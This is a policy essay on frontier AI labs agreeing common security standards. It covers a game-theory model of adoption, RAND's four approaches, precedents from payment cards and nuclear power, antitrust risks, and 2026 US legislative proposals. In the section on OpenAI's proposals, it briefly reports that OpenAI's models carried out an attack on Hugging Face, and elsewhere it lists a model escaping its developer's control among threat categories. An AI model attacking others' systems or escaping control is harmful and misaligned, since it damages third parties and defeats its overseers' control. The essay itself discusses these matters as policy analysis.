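A lab that adopts a strict standard pays the whole cost, while some of the benefit goes to its competitors. A thief could use one lab's stolen model to find flaws in software that every lab runs, and a well-publicised theft could bring new regulation for the whole industry. Each lab may therefore wait for the others to act, even if all of them would be better off under a common standard.

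### Why each lab would rather the other went first

Suppose two labs are considering a standard. Adopting it costs a lab 10 and benefits that lab and its rival by 6 each. The table shows the result for Lab A, then for Lab B.

| | Lab B adopts | Lab B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A adopts | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| Lab A doesn't adopt | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If Lab B adopts the standard, Lab A gets 2 by adopting it too and 6 by staying out. If Lab B stays out, Lab A loses 4 by adopting alone and nothing by staying out. Lab A is 4 better off staying out in both cases, and so is Lab B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs stay out and get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted.

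Whether labs face this dilemma depends on what the standard costs. Even without an agreement, a lab would adopt a measure that cost less than 6. If the measure costs between 6 and 12, labs gain only if they adopt it together. Above 12, each lab loses even if both adopt it, so only the benefit to people outside the labs can justify it. Installing updates quickly probably costs a lab less than it saves, while the shielded buildings of SL5 may well cost more than they save all the labs together.

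Labs make such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If Lab B drops the standard for good once it catches Lab A cheating, Lab A gets 6 once and then nothing, instead of 2 every year. Complying is then the better choice for Lab A if it values each year's result at least two-thirds as much as the previous year's. If Lab B takes two years to notice the cheating, that threshold rises to about 82%. Weak security is easy to hide, so labs need audits partly to trust one another. A lab that expects the next two years to decide the race may not care enough about later years for the threat of losing the standard to deter it from cheating.

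Clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards if a rival is careless work as a threat to that rival. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises such a clause in an older version of Anthropic's policy. The criticism is fair if the rival doesn't care whether Anthropic relaxes its safeguards, but a rival that would suffer from weaker security at Anthropic has a reason to keep its own safeguards in place.

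### Where the numbers could be wrong

A lab's own benefit may be much larger than 6, because security also protects trade secrets that the lab spent billions of dollars developing. If the benefit were 11, the lab would adopt the standard alone. Customers might also pay for security, and contracts worth another 5 would be enough to raise the benefit from 6 to 11. Mitch and colleagues describe an argument against government intervention based on these incentives and on the fact that several labs have voluntarily published security commitments and can afford to carry them out.

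Customers can't easily see how secure a lab is. A bank has good reason to ask how a lab protects the bank's documents, but much less reason to pay for protecting the lab's weights. Mercor apparently lost little business after its data breach. Mitch and colleagues also cite former lab employees who said security was lax because their labs didn't want to slow down. Former employees may judge a company harshly, but they have seen more of its security than its customers have.

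Better security at one lab may also not benefit its rivals. Protecting one lab's private training methods does little for another lab. But a lab that delays a training run to install new controls gives its rivals time to catch up, which makes being the first to adopt them even less attractive.

The example also leaves out the public. If each adoption prevented public harm worth 20, its total benefit would be 32 against a cost of 10, but the lab would still count only its own benefit of 6. Mitch and colleagues found the same problem in the chemical industry, where more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many people stolen weights would put at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly rated at or just below SL3, as one might expect if commercial incentives justify good corporate security but not the security needed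 to stop states.

### How shops and nuclear plants got their rules

Mitch and colleagues looked at how other American industries dealt with this problem. They write that they studied seven regimes, but their overview table lists eight. Their later comparison leaves out only FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies. Payment cards and nuclear power are useful to compare because the two industries reached agreement in nearly opposite ways.

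Around 2000 the big card companies had separate security programmes, so a shop that took several kinds of card faced several sets of rules. Fraud was spreading, and one careless shop could leak card numbers that thieves could then use anywhere. Although no federal law required it, the card companies combined their requirements in 2004 and in 2006 founded a joint council to maintain them.

Card companies were able to agree on a security standard partly because they were mostly writing rules for shops and payment processors, which bear much of the cost. A shop that refuses to comply can lose the right to take cards. Frontier labs would have to follow the rules they wrote. Their closest equivalent to a card network is a supplier they all need, such as a chip maker or cloud company, but several of those suppliers also compete with them.

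The card scheme also has a problem that a lab scheme could share. According to Mitch and colleagues, independent researchers found that some scanning tools used to check businesses missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

The US government developed nuclear power and at first kept the technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies run reactors under a government licence. Companies accepted a regulator in order to enter the business, so nobody had to persuade an existing industry to accept one. Even so, many companies held back until 1957, when Congress limited their liability for accidents.

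US nuclear plant operators started to inspect one another only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. One company's mistake had damaged public trust in all of them, which made it obvious that rivals would benefit from inspecting each other. They set up a joint institute the same year.

Unlike the first nuclear companies, labs would have to accept limits on a business they already run. A government may therefore have to offer them something, as Congress did for nuclear companies in 1957. It could offer intelligence about attackers or help with vetting staff, neither of which labs can easily get elsewhere.

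### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues sketch four ways to organise security for frontier labs and rate each one.

| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | Congress creates a regulator in the Commerce Department that can inspect labs, attack their systems as a test, fine them and suspend their operations | High | High | High |
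| Authorisation for federal use | Labs that want to sell to federal agencies must pass a security assessment | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium writes rules, hires auditors and publishes a list of certified labs | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Labs regulate themselves, while the government shares intelligence, testers and vetting | Low | Low | Low |

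These ratings are judgements based on the case studies, published literature and 17 interviews from early 2025. Relatively few of the interviewees were current lab employees. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach for everyone, because they think the choice depends mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is.

The worked example also suggests choosing between a consortium and a government by cost. A consortium could handle measures that cost less than 12, since these benefit all its members. It would have trouble with more expensive measures, since every member would lose money by agreeing to them. Only a government can require those measures or pay for them.

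Authorisation for federal use gives the government less leverage over large labs than it appears to. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, puts the Pentagon's spending on adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million in 2025. Anthropic spent many times that on computing in a single quarter of 2026. Unless federal business has grown enormously, a large lab could give it up if the security requirements were too expensive.

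Such a scheme would also need outside assessors from the start. The Defense Department once let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. According to Mitch and colleagues, auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures, including multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The department now requires many contractors to hire independent assessors.

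Voluntary cooperation can still help with things that no lab can do alone. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, and joint public and private investment sixth. They ranked first a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence needs no agreement among labs, but labs would still have to be good at detecting theft, because a government can't punish a theft that goes unnoticed.

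### When cooperation becomes a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses. A security standard is also an agreement among competitors, and a strict one can limit output. The draft SL5 standard, for example, would keep a lab's most sensitive models from the public.

Courts usually accept technical standards whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. A 2004 law confirms that this test applies to standards bodies, and it spares them from triple damages if they register with the government. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part in setting a standard, which face the most legal risk when the standard shuts out a rival.

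Companies can use a standard to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, brought 230 new members to a fire-safety association's meeting, which then voted 394 to 390 against approving plastic conduit. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel company immunity from antitrust liability. If a few large labs wrote a standard that open-weight developers couldn't meet, the labs might face a similar lawsuit.

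Labs already face a lawsuit over alleged cooperation. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

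The suit concerns slowing AI down rather than protecting weights. A joint rule to encrypt checkpoints should be fairly safe legally, because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. A joint rule against training more capable models before reaching SL4 would be much riskier, since a plaintiff could argue that it amounts to a slowdown. The lawsuit may therefore discourage labs from agreeing on the measures that would delay them the most.

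Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for ordinary controls. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and keep prices and release dates out of their discussions. A binding law would remove most of the antitrust risk, because a lab that obeys a regulator isn't making an agreement with its rivals.

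### What each side would give up

Large labs mostly want room to choose their own methods, and they have a good argument for it, since a detailed rule can be out of date within months. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what labs already did became law. But a law that copies current practice adds little security. CSIS also found that every text except Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law requires measures against unauthorised access to models.

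OpenAI has since asked for more in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which urges governments to require developers, the services that host models, and even users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI's own models had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. The wider duty makes sense because model weights are often on other companies' machines, but it would also spread the cost beyond the labs.

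Smaller firms worry about the fixed costs of security. A security programme costing $50 million a year would be 1% of the budget of a lab that spends $5 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $100 million. Exempting small firms would protect competition, but a thief could then steal a nearly equal model from an exempt lab. Basing the requirements on a model's capabilities avoids this gap, provided the government helps small firms pay, perhaps through shared secure facilities.

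Developers of open-weight models have a more basic objection, which is that a standard requiring SL3 for every model above some level of ability would effectively ban them from publishing the weights of those models. Supporters of open release value being able to inspect a model and run it without depending on its maker. Labs that keep their weights secret can answer that security is worth less to them if an equivalent model is free to download a few months later. The standard's drafters could leave decisions about publication to legislators and require open-weight developers only to protect unreleased models, training data and the integrity of what they publish.

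Security agencies know the most about foreign attackers, but sharing that knowledge can expose their sources. The agencies may also prefer vetting rules that would exclude many of the labs' foreign researchers. In exchange for regular warnings about attacks, a lab might accept stricter vetting for the few people who handle model weights.

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would estimate the public benefit of stronger security at close to zero. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precedent for poor security at an AI company seriously harming society. Strict rules could also slow useful research and help foreign competitors. But doubters can still support any measure that costs less than 12 in the example, because the labs would gain from it. People who disagree about catastrophe could therefore agree on a fairly strong baseline, though probably not on SL5.

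### Proposals in Washington in 2026

The Trump administration came into office opposed to regulating AI, but changed course somewhat after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered requiring the government to review the most capable models. Its June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme, in which companies give the government access to models before release.

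The Trump administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers. Even if labs treat the framework as compulsory, it can't serve as a common security standard while it is unpublished, because outsiders can't check whether a lab meets it. Testing what a model can do also doesn't protect the model from theft.

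In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the labs could pay, would report such a risk within 72 hours.

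These terms suit theft poorly. A thief can take a model before anyone asks to release it, and a stolen copy may do no harm for a year, so an imminent risk would be hard to show in time. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Amodei later said that his staff had written the text after some congressional offices asked for it, and that he hadn't read it himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

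Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that some senators discussed a broader duty, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A security standard would help define "reasonable", but following common practice might not be enough. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. A similar ruling against a lab would give the whole industry a reason to improve its security, even if labs had not agreed on a standard.

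The November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which lists no author, deals with theft more directly. Under it, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to write a common hazard scale with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners inside the labs would test whether those safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

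The proposal models its scale on those used for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. A regulator can measure how much plutonium a building holds, but no comparable unit exists for a model's danger, which further training can change. The worked example shows that labs need a way to trust one another, and the examiners would give them one. However, the detailed penalties apply only to AI for military and intelligence work, so it isn't clear what would happen to a lab that sold only to businesses and ignored an examiner's findings.

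By early December, Congress had three substantial proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside labs and require models to meet government standards.

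The SAFE AI Act comes closest to RAND's first approach, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Its standards would also need to cover the protection of model weights, since a model can pass every safety test and still be easy to steal. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That leaves little time to find auditors who can also judge a lab's defences against spies.

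### Agreement between governments

Governments already agree that models should be protected, but not on which models to cover. CSIS notes that the European Union sets a lower computing threshold than the American bills and can add smaller models individually. With a shared list of controls, each government could still choose which models to cover, and a lab would have to build its defences only once.

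Other governments may still be wary of a standard written in the US. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the US government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Countries whose citizens can suddenly lose access have a reason to build their own models and write their own rules.

Agreement with China is harder, because American agencies regard it as one of the main attackers. Neither country would let the other inspect its labs or learn how it detects intruders. But a criminal group could steal a model in either country and use it against companies in the other. The two governments could each require protection against criminals and insiders, check their own labs, and leave defences against each other out of the agreement.
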